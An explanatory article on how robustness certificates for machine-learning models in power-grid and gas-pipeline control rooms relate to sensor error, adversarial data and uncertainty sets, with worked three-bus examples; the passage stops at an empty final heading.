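# Certifying that AI decisions in power grids and pipelines withstand measurement noise and interference

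## How grids and pipelines are measured, and where AI advises their operators

Operators of power grids and gas pipelines have to keep them within physical limits at every moment, using measurements that are never exact. They increasingly use machine-learning models, which learn a task from examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote, to forecast demand, flag dangerous conditions and recommend settings. A robustness certificate is a proof that such a model's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, such as every reading within 2% of the one received. How useful a certificate is in a control room depends on how the instruments fail and which decisions the model influences.

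### One overloaded line

A small example grid has three buses, A, B and C. A bus is a connection point, usually inside a substation, where generators, loads (the customers' demand) and lines meet. Three identical lines join the buses in a triangle. A city at C draws 900 MW. A power station at A supplies its maximum of 750 MW at €40 per MWh, and another at B supplies the remaining 150 MW at €70 per MWh.

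Electricity flows along every available path, with more of it on paths of lower impedance. Two-thirds of A's output reaches the city on the direct line A–C, and one-third goes through B. Likewise, one-third of B's output goes through A. Line A–C therefore carries ⅔ × 750 + ⅓ × 150 = 550 MW. Suppose its thermal limit, above which the conductor overheats and sags, is 500 MW. Operators usually fix such an overload by redispatch, moving generation from one place to another. Each megawatt moved from A to B takes a third of a megawatt off the line, so the operator has to move 150 MW to remove the 50 MW overload. A drops to 600 MW, B rises to 300 MW, the line carries 500 MW, and the hourly bill rises from €40,500 to €45,000.

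The 550 MW reading starts at the substation, where instrument transformers scale the line's current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle. A remote terminal unit converts them to numbers and sends them to the control centre over SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the grid's telemetry and remote-control system. State estimation software then reconciles the reading with many others to produce one consistent estimate of voltages and flows. Other programs check that estimate against the grid's limits and, if one is exceeded, compute a remedy, which the operator accepts or changes. An AI model can perform any of these later steps or supply inputs to them.

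If the meter on A–C reads 11 MW low, an error of 2%, an operator who sized the shift from that meter alone would see 539 MW and move 117 MW instead of 150. The line would then carry 511 MW while the display showed 500.

### The calculations behind the decision

Power flow is the calculation that finds the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line, given what each generator injects and each load draws. For a single line between buses *i* and *j*, ignoring losses, the power is

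$$P_{ij} = \frac{V_i V_j}{x_{ij}} \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current), $V$ is the size of the voltage at each end, and $\theta$ is its phase angle, which tells how far the voltage wave at one bus runs ahead of the wave at another. Engineers state these quantities in per unit (pu), as fractions of a base value: a 400 kV bus that sits at 392 kV is at 0.98 pu. Operators typically hold voltages between about 0.95 and 1.05 pu, though the limits vary from grid to grid.

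The sine makes the problem nonlinear. "DC" power flow, a common approximation for alternating-current grids despite its name, makes it linear by setting every voltage to 1 pu and replacing the sine of the angle with the angle itself. This substitution overstates the flow by about 0.5% at an angle of 10 degrees and by almost 5% at 30 degrees. Because DC power flow fixes every voltage, it cannot reveal a voltage problem.

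Optimal power flow (OPF) looks for the cheapest generator settings that respect both the physics and the limits. The redispatch above is a DC-OPF small enough to solve by hand. AC-OPF keeps the sine, the voltages and the reactive power (the part of the power that swings back and forth and supports voltage), and is much harder to solve.

The answer of 600 and 300 MW also leaves the grid vulnerable to the loss of a line. If lightning takes out line B–C, all 900 MW has to reach the city over A–C, at nearly twice that line's rating. The grid therefore fails N-1 security, the requirement that it stay within limits after the loss of any single component. Security-constrained OPF enforces this requirement by adding a copy of the limits for each possible loss, which makes it slow. The computing time forces ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, to narrow the studies it runs in real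 time, according to its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Much of the interest in AI for grids comes from this bottleneck.

### Pipelines have a longer memory

Gas flows from high pressure to low and loses pressure to friction. Compressor stations, commonly 60 to 160 km apart, restore the pressure. Most operating limits are pressures, including a maximum that the steel can safely hold and a minimum that customers' equipment or contracts require.

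A grid has to match generation to load from second to second, but a gas pipeline can deliver more than it receives for hours because the pipe stores gas, called line pack. A 100 km stretch with an inner diameter of 0.9 m encloses about 64,000 cubic metres. At an average pressure of 60 bar, it holds roughly 3.8 million cubic metres of gas as measured at atmospheric pressure (somewhat more in practice, since natural gas compresses more readily than an ideal gas). Letting the average fall to 50 bar releases around 640,000 cubic metres. If the average pressure reads 0.1 bar too high, the operator overestimates the stored gas by about 6,400 cubic metres, and a small leak can cause a similar discrepancy.

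### What the instruments deliver

The figures below are typical of well-kept equipment. Individual installations can be much worse.

| Instrument | What it measures | How often | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA telemetry | Voltage size, power flows, switch positions | Every 2 to 10 seconds | 1 to 2% |
| Phasor measurement unit | Size and angle of voltage and current, frequency | Often 30 to 60 times a second | Up to 1% |
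| Smart meter | Energy use, often voltage | Every 15 to 60 minutes, often delivered hours later | 0.5 to 2% |
| Pipeline pressure transmitter | Pressure | Every few seconds to minutes | About 0.1% of its range |
| Pipeline flow meter | Volume or mass flow | Every few seconds to minutes | 0.5 to 1% at sales points, more elsewhere |

Phasor measurement units are the instruments that measure phase angles directly. They stamp each reading with satellite time, accurate to about a microsecond, so that engineers can compare voltage waves at places hundreds of kilometres apart. On a 60 Hz grid, a timing error of 26 microseconds shifts the measured angle by 0.57 degrees, which is enough to use up the entire 1% error allowance.

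An error percentage hides several different troubles. One way to write a reading $z$ at time $t$ is

$$z(t) = x(t-\tau) + b + e(t) + a(t)$$

where $x$ is the true value. Noise, $e$, is random scatter, and averaging 100 independent readings shrinks it tenfold. Bias, $b$, is a steady offset, for instance from a badly calibrated transformer, and averaging does nothing to it. Delay, $\tau$, matters most when things change fast: if a wind farm is ramping up by 20 MW a minute, a reading ten seconds old is already more than 3 MW behind. Sometimes no reading arrives at all. Control centres commonly carry the last good value forward, which turns missing data into a delay of unknown length.

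Deliberate falsification, $a$, differs from other errors because an attacker chooses it. An attacker who controls several instruments can make their false readings agree, whereas readings corrupted by independent faults rarely do. State estimation catches many bad readings by checking them against neighbouring ones, but a coordinated set of false readings can pass this check.

Ordinary faults do a lot of damage even without an attacker. ERCOT traced most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to wrong input data for its dispatch software, and its rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months. It also describes much of the data its applications accumulate as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. Bad records harm an AI model in both training and operation, because the same records serve as training examples and live inputs.

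### What a neural network does with a reading

The standard object of certification is the ReLU network, short for rectified linear unit. It takes a list of numbers $x$, such as loads and voltages, and passes it through $K$ layers:

$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_k = \max(W_k z_{k-1} + b_k,\ 0), \qquad y = W_{K+1} z_K + b_{K+1}$$

Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and replaces every negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ until the outputs $y$ match known answers on a large set of examples. The network is a function made of flat pieces. It follows one linear formula as long as the same units stay at zero, and the formula changes when the input crosses into a region where a different set of units is zero.

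Engineers normally judge such a network by its score on test examples that they held back from training. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, trained networks to predict how far a planned North Sea wind hub would be from instability after the loss of a component. They explain that the score is not enough because it does not measure what the network does at points outside the test set. Testing every point is impractical even for small models, since ten inputs at ten levels each make ten billion combinations.

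The untried points may include adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model give a wrong output. To see why these can exist, suppose that, near some operating point, a network's output depends on 1,000 readings with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Random errors of 0.01 pu on every reading mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.03. An attacker who matches the sign of each error to the sign of its weight moves the output by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, about thirty times as far, without making any error larger. If the network classifies a grid as secure whenever its output is above zero, this shift may well change the classification.

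This concern applies to energy systems as well as image recognition. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes several studies in which Saman Zonouz's laboratory tricked AI systems with false or manipulated data. Zonouz concludes from them that the grid should be built to keep operating safely when an AI system fails, rather than to rely on AI that never fails.

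### Where AI is already at work

AI serves in this chain as a forecaster, security classifier, optimal power flow (OPF) proxy, controller, leak detector and language-model assistant. Control rooms have adopted some of these much more than others.

Forecasting is an established use of AI in grid operation. ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast how much energy the batteries on its system hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. It updates these forecasts hourly, looking two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven types of model, most of them decision trees or combinations of trees, and adds a neural network for some extreme weather. The mix of models matters for certification because a proof technique built for ReLU networks does not carry over directly to a forest of decision trees. *Utilities turn to AI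 to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists demand forecasting among the main applications for utilities, and Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes a partnership between the utility Santee Cooper and Google on AI-driven forecasting.

A security classifier labels an operating state secure or insecure without running a long series of simulations. The evidence for these classifiers still comes mostly from research. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, mentions security assessment among the tasks on which researchers have tried supervised learning, but names no control room that depends on it. Conventional tools are also improving. TenneT, which operates the Dutch high-voltage grid, runs its continuous security studies on an in-house analysis platform with at least ten times the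 performance of earlier tools, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). This somewhat weakens the case for classifiers, which rested largely on speed.

The OPF proxy is a network that imitates an OPF solver. *AI for Power Systems* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes a "predict and repair" design, in which the network predicts the generator settings and a repair step then adjusts them so that generation equals load and enough reserve remains. In one security-constrained case study, the time to get an answer fell from two and a half hours to under 10 milliseconds. However, a repair that restores the balance can still overload a line. In the three-bus grid, a repair that adds 10 MW of generation increases the flow on A–C by between 3 and 7 MW, depending on which station supplies it.

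Van Hentenryck concludes that AI is ready for critical power system applications. Operators have been slower to agree. ERCOT lists machine learning for security-constrained optimal power flow (OPF) as a potential use, and Stewart and colleagues describe OPF surrogates as developed by researchers, while the industry still approaches fully autonomous optimisation with caution. Nobody disputes the speed, but it is still unclear how wrong a fast answer can be on an unusual day, and average accuracy does not measure this.

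AI controllers act on the grid themselves, or come close to it. The clearest case in operation is a tool at Swissgrid, Switzerland's national grid operator, which predicts imbalances between generation and consumption, picks the cheapest offers of balancing power and activates them without waiting for a person (Swissgrid, 2026). It went into full operation between January and May 2025, and operators regularly check its results. Staff hardly used the tool in its earlier, advisory form, so Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. In the United States, Stewart and colleagues point to Entergy Louisiana, whose AI system uses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure and reroute power, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages.

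More often the software only recommends. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes TenneT's GridOptions, which proposes switching actions for the same day or the next to steer power away from congested lines. Switching costs far less than redispatch, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* counts GridOptions among the first AI-based decision-support tools in transmission control rooms and stresses that these tools leave the decision to people. NESO, Britain's system operator, found tools of this general type partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged the technology to be at an early stage. Control by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error in a simulator, is still mostly a research topic.

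Pipeline operators routinely use software to detect leaks. Most of this software is physics-based. It compares what enters the pipeline with what leaves, corrects for line pack (the fluid held in the pipe), and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Learned detectors are newer. The public evidence on them comes largely from simulations and test rigs, and it is hard to establish how many pipelines rely on one day to day.

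Language-model assistants have advanced fastest. In September 2025 Stewart and colleagues described the assistant at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) as a pilot. By the summer of 2026 it was in production, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account by Khuhro, an executive of the vendor, OATI. In under eight minutes each night, the system reviews more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service the next day, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro also reports that someone asked the developers how they test for a critical event that the model misses. The panel's answer was to benchmark against classical methods and keep people as a second line of defence, which is sensible but doesn't limit how large a miss could be.

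Most other assistants are at an earlier stage. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from the US industry's research institute, shows a demonstration tool that answers questions about grid alarms, alongside prototypes that set up and run grid studies. Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented GridCompanion in April 2026. It supports control-room staff in their analyses without intervening in the grid (VDE, 2026), and it runs entirely on the operator's own computers. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR, describes an assistant that also runs this way, citing security rules that keep cloud services out of this work. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding more tools to support operators in real time.

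Uneven or unauditable output keeps utilities from using AI more widely, according to Wilden. One expert in Wilden's account doubts that most utilities could reconstruct what data an AI system had read before it acted.

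## What a robustness certificate states and what it leaves out

Good records let a utility reconstruct an AI decision after the event. Engineers obtain a robustness certificate beforehand. It is a proof of the form

$$f(x) \in F \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

where $f$ is the model, $X$ is the uncertainty set (the inputs that the proof allows for, given sensor and forecast error) and $F$ is the set of acceptable outputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a yearly contest between verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs. Each problem in the contest consists of these three parts and a time limit. A verifier may prove the statement, find an input that breaks it, or run out of time. In the last case the question stays open, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a fault.

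### A certificate small enough to check by hand

Suppose that the city in the three-bus grid now draws 870 MW, and that the meters show 600 MW leaving station A and 270 MW leaving station B. A very simple model estimates the flow on line A–C as

$$f(A, B) = \tfrac{2}{3}A + \tfrac{1}{3}B$$

which gives 490 MW, against a limit of 500. If each meter may be wrong by up to 2% of its reading, A produces at most 612 MW and B at most 275.4 MW. The flow is then at most 499.8 MW, and the certificate holds with 0.2 MW to spare.

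With errors of up to 3%, the stations could be producing 618 and 278.1 MW. The flow could then reach 504.7 MW, which is 4.7 MW above the limit, so the certificate fails. This excess is the worst-case violation. However, if the operator knows that the city draws exactly 870 MW, some combinations in this $X$ cannot occur, because the two stations cannot both be producing more than their meters show. The worst remaining case is 608.1 MW from A and 261.9 MW from B, which puts 492.7 MW on the line, and the certificate holds again.

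The same effect appears on larger grids. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, brought certificates of this kind to power systems by applying them to security classifiers. On a 162-bus test grid, they proved that the network would not classify a state as "safe" as generator outputs rose from zero to 59.4% of each generator's range when $X$ ignored the balance between generation and load, and to 65.2% when $X$ included it. The nearest state that was actually safe was at 66.2%.

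The choice of $F$ is a judgement about what counts as harm. $F$ can require the same answer throughout $X$, a number within some tolerance, or an output that respects given limits. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) gives the example of an OPF proxy that should not exceed any limit by more than 1%. Under that rule, line A–C may carry 505 MW, and the 3% case passes even without the power balance. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) likewise uses certified bounds on the worst-case violation, which either show that the settings are safe or give a maximum size for any violation.

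The proof also applies to only one particular $f$. Retraining changes the weights, so the old certificate does not cover the new network, no matter how similar the two networks' test scores are.

Engineers often look for the largest $X$ for which the guarantee holds, rather than checking a given value. In the example, this is a meter error of 2.04%. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks designed for easy certification, calls this kind of number a "certificate" and warns that researchers use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently.

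### One operating point or the whole range

The hand-checked certificate is local, meaning that it covers only values near one reading, so the operator needs a new proof for each new reading. On a 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis needed 5.5 seconds on average to find the certified region around an operating point, or 0.3 seconds after setting 80% of the neural network's weights to zero. SCADA readings arrive every 2 to 10 seconds, so certification with the original network might not keep up even on a grid this small.

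A global certificate covers a whole operating range in advance. Some state a fixed property, for instance that no load between 0 and 200 MW leads the model to recommend settings that overload a line. Others bound how far an input error of a given size can move the model's output anywhere in the range, as in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022).

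The flow formula has a simple bound of this second sort. If neither reading is wrong by more than $e$ MW, the estimate is wrong by at most $e$ MW. An operator can check any state by subtraction, which is fast but crude. With readings of 600 and 270 MW, the larger 2% error is 12 MW. Adding that to the estimate of 490 MW gives 502 MW, which is over the limit, so the state fails this check even though it passes the local calculation.

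A classifier cannot keep its answer constant around every point unless it gives every input the same answer, because some inputs will always lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two answers. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) explain this problem in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* and add an output that means "cannot certify". The global requirement then becomes that any two inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other receive the same answer, unless at least one of them receives "cannot certify".

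Someone also has to define the whole range of inputs. According to *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally does not exist. This is true of photographs, but grid inputs are easier to describe because generator limits and the power balance rule out many impossible ones. Those constraints still miss some patterns, for example that the output of wind farms in one region rises and falls together.

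### Every input, or most of them

A deterministic certificate allows no exceptions within $X$. A probabilistic one allows some, and its value depends on where the randomness comes from.

In the earlier example of a network with 1,000 readings, random errors typically moved the output by about 0.03, and an attacker's errors moved it by 1. Suppose the output is 0.5 above the threshold for "secure". Independent random errors would change the answer only if they moved the output about sixteen times as far as they typically do, which will practically never happen, so a probabilistic certificate against noise is easy to obtain. A deterministic certificate is impossible for the same network and the same size of error, because an attacker's errors could push the output below the threshold. The certificate an operator needs depends on whether someone might be choosing the errors.

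Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use an even weaker measure. They add random noise to a whole data set many times and estimate a level that the average squared error stays below with, say, 95% probability. This average can be low even when the error for one dangerous state is large.

The randomness can also come from the checking. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) certifies a screening tool that decides which possible outages need a full AC power flow calculation. The tool ranks the outages by danger using a fast linear estimate, then runs the full calculation on a random sample of them. It uses the results to set the danger score below which it may skip the rest. If more than 15% of the skippable outages would overload a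 line, the chance of drawing 15 of them at random and finding no overload would be less than 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%. Fifteen draws with no overload therefore show with 90% confidence that at most 15% of the skippable outages are dangerous. Lowering that limit to 5% at the same confidence takes 45 draws with no overload.

This guarantee does not depend on how good the fast estimate is. On a 1,354-bus test grid under stress, a conventional linear screen skipped a set of outages, 33.5% of which would have overloaded a line. With the random audit, the share was 1.1%, using 47% of the computation needed to check every outage. But the certificate limits only the share of skipped outages that are dangerous. If the tool skips 1,000 outages under a 5% limit, about 50 could be dangerous without making the certificate false, and one of those outages could happen. Manoharan therefore recommends the method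 for triage, but not where policy requires a check of every outage.

### What testing can and cannot show

A test score covers only the sampled states. Attack-based testing goes further by using a program to search $X$ for an input that makes the model fail. Finding such an input rules out the certificate, but if the program finds none, one may still exist that the search missed.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) show in *SoundnessBench* that a network can pass an attack test and still misclassify inputs the test was meant to catch. They trained 26 models to misclassify particular inputs while resisting attack everywhere else, then discarded every planted failure that a stronger attack could find. This left 206 known failures that attack-based testing misses. Because they planted these failures deliberately, the result doesn't measure how common such failures are in an ordinary grid model.

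### Robust models that give bad answers

Robustness describes how a model's output responds to errors in its input, while accuracy describes whether the output is right. In grid engineering, stability is a property of the physical system. A grid is stable if it settles again after a small disturbance, so a model can be robust in reporting that a grid is unstable. Resilience is the ability to return to acceptable operation after a disturbance has pushed the system out of it. A certificate for a single output doesn't cover what happens over time, so recovery needs a different kind of proof, about a sequence of control actions.

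A classifier that always answers "unsafe" is perfectly robust, since no measurement error can change its answer. It can also look accurate when few states are safe. In a 14-bus case that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis studied, only 15 of 1,500 test states were safe, so this classifier would score 99.0%. Their trained network scored 99.8% but classified 3 of the 15 safe states as unsafe. They also report that the network classified more than 99% of test states correctly and continued to do so under any measurement error of up to 1%. The constant classifier would score 99.0% on this measure for errors of any size. Such figures mean little unless they are reported separately for safe and unsafe states.

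A model can also have a valid certificate and be wrong. One of the networks for the 9-bus grid provably answers "safe" for every state within 32.7% of the point where load and generation are at their minimum, but extensive sampling put the edge of the truly safe region at 31.7%. The network is therefore guaranteed to label some unsafe states between those two limits as safe. Robustness ensures that the model gives the answer it would have given with perfect instruments, even if that answer is wrong.

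Near the true security boundary, a small change in a reading can change the correct answer, so a model should not be required to keep its answer constant. With 600 MW from A, line A–C carries 499 MW if B produces 297 MW and 501 MW if B produces 303 MW. These states differ by 2% in one reading but lie on opposite sides of the boundary. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes definitions of failure that agree far from a boundary but differ near it. Under one, the model fails if its answer changes; under another, it fails if its answer is wrong for the altered input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) objects that the second is usually impossible to measure because the altered inputs are unlabelled. Grid engineers can often label them by simulating the altered state, as Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did to separate true boundary crossings from adversarial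 examples.

An operator who sees only a noisy reading $\hat{x}$ needs a one-sided property:

$$f(\hat{x}) = \text{safe} \;\Rightarrow\; x \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in X(\hat{x})$$

where $S$ is the set of states that really are secure and $X(\hat{x})$ contains every true state compatible with the reading. If that set straddles the boundary, the model should answer "unsafe" or decline to answer. This caution costs money. With 2% meters, the flow on A–C is uncertain by about 10 MW near its limit, so the operator has to keep 10 MW of the line unused. That means moving 30 MW from A to B, at €900 an hour. The property is also harder to prove than constancy, because the proof has to cover the physics that defines $S$ as well as the network.

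### From the certificate to a safe grid

Even the right certificate is a statement about a model. To conclude from it that the grid will operate safely, an operator has to accept that the true input lies in $X$, that $F$ captures safety, that the physical model holds, and that the verifier and the deployed software are correct.

In the 2% example, a calibration test that found a meter 3% off would disprove the premise about $X$. If A is actually producing 618 MW and B's meter is exact, the line carries 502 MW, yet the certificate remains mathematically true. Stale or deliberately falsified readings can have the same effect, so the choice of $X$ matters a great deal.

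The premise about $F$ fails if some state satisfies $F$ and still damages equipment or cuts off customers. The state with 600 and 270 MW is within the limit on A–C but, like the earlier dispatch, fails N-1 security. Manoharan's certificate covers only thermal overloads. It leaves out voltage limits and outages that split the grid in two.

The physical model can be wrong, and measurements or a more detailed simulation can reveal the error. The flow formula assumes three identical lines. If the reactance of A–C is 10% lower than the database value, the line carries 507 MW even when both meters are accurate. On Manoharan's largest test grid under stress, the linear estimate missed the overload in 97% of the outages that caused one in the full AC calculation. Manoharan's audit guards against that error but assumes the AC model is correct.

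A single input inside $X$ for which the running program gives an output outside $F$ falsifies the premise about software. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found such inputs for 8,682 of 10,000 test images by exploiting a bug in Leino and colleagues' published certifier. Even a bug-free verifier would not guarantee the premise, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the computer's additions, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the change.

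Rounding seems to matter very little for models whose weights have not been tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched three such models and found no certified test image that rounding could turn into a failure at the usual error sizes. After Murray altered one model's weights to magnify its rounding errors, 24 of its 9,549 certificates proved false, though its test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

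## Describing the uncertainty in sensor readings and forecasts

A certificate covers only the errors in its uncertainty set, even if the software is flawless. An engineer must build this set from what the utility knows about its meters and forecasts. That knowledge may be a range for each reading, a region that constrains several readings jointly, a probability distribution, a family of distributions, a list of scenarios or a record of past errors. The choice of description can determine whether a given line passes or fails at a given moment.

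### A range for each reading

The simplest uncertainty set gives every reading $\hat{x}_i$ its own maximum error $e_i$:

$$X = \{x : |x_i - \hat{x}_i| \le e_i \text{ for every } i\}$$

Engineers call a set with a separate error limit for each reading a box, because with two readings it is a rectangle. The 2% and 3% sets for stations A and B were boxes until the power balance ruled out some combinations of readings. Engineers can use a box without knowing the probabilities of the errors, but they must be confident that no error exceeds its limit.

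The limits should come from calibration, in which a laboratory compares the instrument with a more accurate one. A calibration is traceable if an unbroken chain of such comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, links the instrument to a national measurement standard.

It takes some care to turn the limits for instruments into a limit for a quantity that software calculates from them. Negri (2026), in *AI-Based Measurement Architectures in Electrical Power Systems*, considers substations whose voltage and current transformers are accurate to within 0.5%. Apparent power $S$ is voltage times current. Negri combines the two errors with the rule for independent errors in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which measurement laboratories follow:

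$$\frac{u(S)}{S} = \sqrt{(0.5\%)^2 + (0.5\%)^2} = 0.707\%$$

If two transformers each have an error of up to ±0.5%, a box, which gives each error its own range, allows for a combined error of 1.0%, because both errors may be at their limits in the same direction. Taking the root sum of squares of the two limits gives 0.707%, which describes a typical error and is not a bound. If each error is equally likely to lie anywhere within ±0.5%, the combined error exceeds 0.707% in about 9% of cases. Much of a transformer's error is a fixed bias, so these cases would mostly be particular pairs of transformers whose combined error is always too large. At those substations, a certificate that allowed for only 0.707% would rest on a false premise.

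A class 0.5 current transformer has a 0.5% error limit only near its rated current. At 5% of rated current, the international standard allows an error of 1.5%, so an uncertainty box with percentage bounds set for a heavily loaded line is too small for a lightly loaded one.

Boxes can also be far too conservative. Every box has a corner where all the errors have the worst possible sign, as in the attack on the network with 1,000 readings, but errors from meters that no one has tampered with almost never combine this way.

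### Shapes that tie readings together

A polytope is a region with flat sides, $X = \{x : Ax \le b\}$. In practice it is often a box with some corners cut off by physical constraints, such as the power balance (a later section gives its measured effect on a larger grid). A slightly wrong constraint can exclude the true state. If the lines lose 2% of the 870 MW in the three-bus example, generation exceeds the city's demand by about 17 MW, which is more than a 2% error on either station's meter. The balance equation therefore needs some slack to allow for this loss.

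An ellipsoid describes errors that tend to rise and fall together:

$$X = \{x : (x - \hat{x})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \hat{x}) \le r^2\}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely each error spreads and how strongly each pair of errors is correlated, and $r$ sets the size of the ellipsoid centered at $\hat{x}$. If a line's flow is a weighted sum $c^\top x$, its highest value in the ellipsoid is $c^\top \hat{x} + r\sqrt{c^\top \Sigma c}$.

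Suppose the forecast errors of two wind farms each have a standard deviation of 10 MW, the correlation between them is 0.8, and $r$ is 2. On a line that carries the output of both farms, the ellipsoid gives a maximum flow of 38 MW above forecast, only slightly less than the 40 MW given by a box of ±20 MW per farm. On a line between the farms, where they push power in opposite directions and the flow depends on the difference in their outputs, the ellipsoid gives 13 MW and the box still gives 40 MW.

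This saving depends on the correlation, which engineers estimate mostly from ordinary weather. When a storm front reaches one farm an hour before the other, the correlation may disappear, which would raise the 13 MW to 28 MW. The size $r$ must also increase with the number of readings to keep the same coverage. With Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors, an ellipsoid with $r = 2$ contains the true state 95% of the time for one reading, 86% for two and only 5% for ten. For ten readings, 95% coverage requires $r = 4.3$.

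### Rules that tolerate a small risk

A chance constraint lets a limit fail with some small probability $\varepsilon$:

$$P(\text{flow} \le \text{limit}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

For example, a line might have a mean flow of 80 MW, a standard deviation of 8 MW and a limit of 100 MW, under a rule that allows a 1% risk of overload. The limit is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so if the errors are Gaussian, the probability of overload is 0.6% and the line passes.

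If the engineer knows only the mean and the variance, the best available guarantee is Cantelli's inequality, which says that a quantity lies $k$ or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + k^2}$$

For $k = 2.5$ this is 13.8%, and the line fails. A fairly ordinary situation comes close to this worst-case bound. A flow that stays at 76.8 MW most of the time and jumps to 100 MW about one hour in seven has this mean and standard deviation. A factory with a 23 MW furnace could produce that pattern.

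| What the engineer knows about the error | Chance of reaching the limit at a mean flow of 80 MW | Highest mean flow under the 1% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 8 MW | 0.6% | 81 MW |
| One peak, standard deviation 8 MW | At most 6.1% | 47 MW |
| Standard deviation 8 MW, nothing else | At most 13.8% | 20 MW |
| Never more than 24 MW, no probabilities | Possible, chance unknown | 76 MW |

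No operator would leave four-fifths of a line's capacity unused to satisfy Cantelli's inequality, so it is strongly tempting to assume that errors are Gaussian. This assumption matters most in the tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest.

A chance constraint also treats a 1 MW overload the same as a 50 MW overload, and it usually applies to one line at a time. If 100 lines are each overloaded in 1% of hours and the overloads never coincide, some line is overloaded in every hour.

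### Every distribution close to the data

In distributionally robust optimisation, the engineer chooses a family of distributions instead of a single one and looks for a decision that meets the rule under every distribution in the family. For the family of all distributions with a given mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality gives the worst-case probability of exceeding a limit.

Another common family contains every distribution within some Wasserstein distance of the recorded data. This distance is the average amount by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a utility has recorded 100 flows against a limit of 100 MW, and the highest were 98, 96, 94 and 92 MW. Moving one record by 1 MW adds 0.01 MW to the distance. Raising the top three records to the limit takes 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 MW, or a distance of 0.12 MW. A family with that radius therefore includes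 a distribution that reaches the limit 3% of the time, although none of the recorded flows did. With a radius of 0.20 MW, the figure is 4%.

Guaranteeing that the family contains the true distribution requires independent records and a radius that shrinks very slowly as they accumulate. With ten uncertain inputs, halving the radius takes roughly a thousand times as much data. In practice, engineers tend to choose a radius that works well on held-out records, which is sensible but gives up the formal guarantee. The family is also centred on past records, so a new wind farm or a change in the network can put the true distribution well outside it.

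### Lists of possible futures

A scenario is one complete possible future, for example 24 hourly values of wind and load. The operator lists scenarios and requires the decision to work in all of them.

If a fixed recommendation has no failures in 45 independent scenarios, the operator can be 90% confident that its failure rate is at most 5%, by the same calculation as in the audit of skipped outages. If the operator tunes the recommendation on those same scenarios, the number required depends on how many quantities are adjustable. One still requires 45 scenarios, two require 77, and ten require about 280. These numbers hold for convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. DC-OPF is convex, but AC-OPF generally is not. The numbers don't apply to a neural network that has learned thousands of weights from the scenarios, so the network must be tested on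 new ones.

The scenarios also have to come from the true distribution, including the way errors persist from hour to hour. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, tested this on the measured power of a 448-GPU computing cluster. They started from a forecast whose hourly ranges were about right and drew each hour independently. The resulting scenarios fluctuated much more than the real load. The reserve based on them was 9.43 kW and fell short in 3.3% of cases, compared with a target of 10%. Reordering the draws to follow the pattern of past errors reduced the reserve to 7.59 kW and raised the shortfall rate to 7.6%, closer to the target.

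In that case, ignoring the persistence of errors only wasted money. It could be dangerous wherever errors add up over a day, as they do in a battery or in a pipeline's stored gas. Consecutive errors in the day-ahead forecasts had a correlation of 0.90. If that correlation decays geometrically with time, the total error over 24 hours is about 3.5 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent.

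### Ranges from past errors

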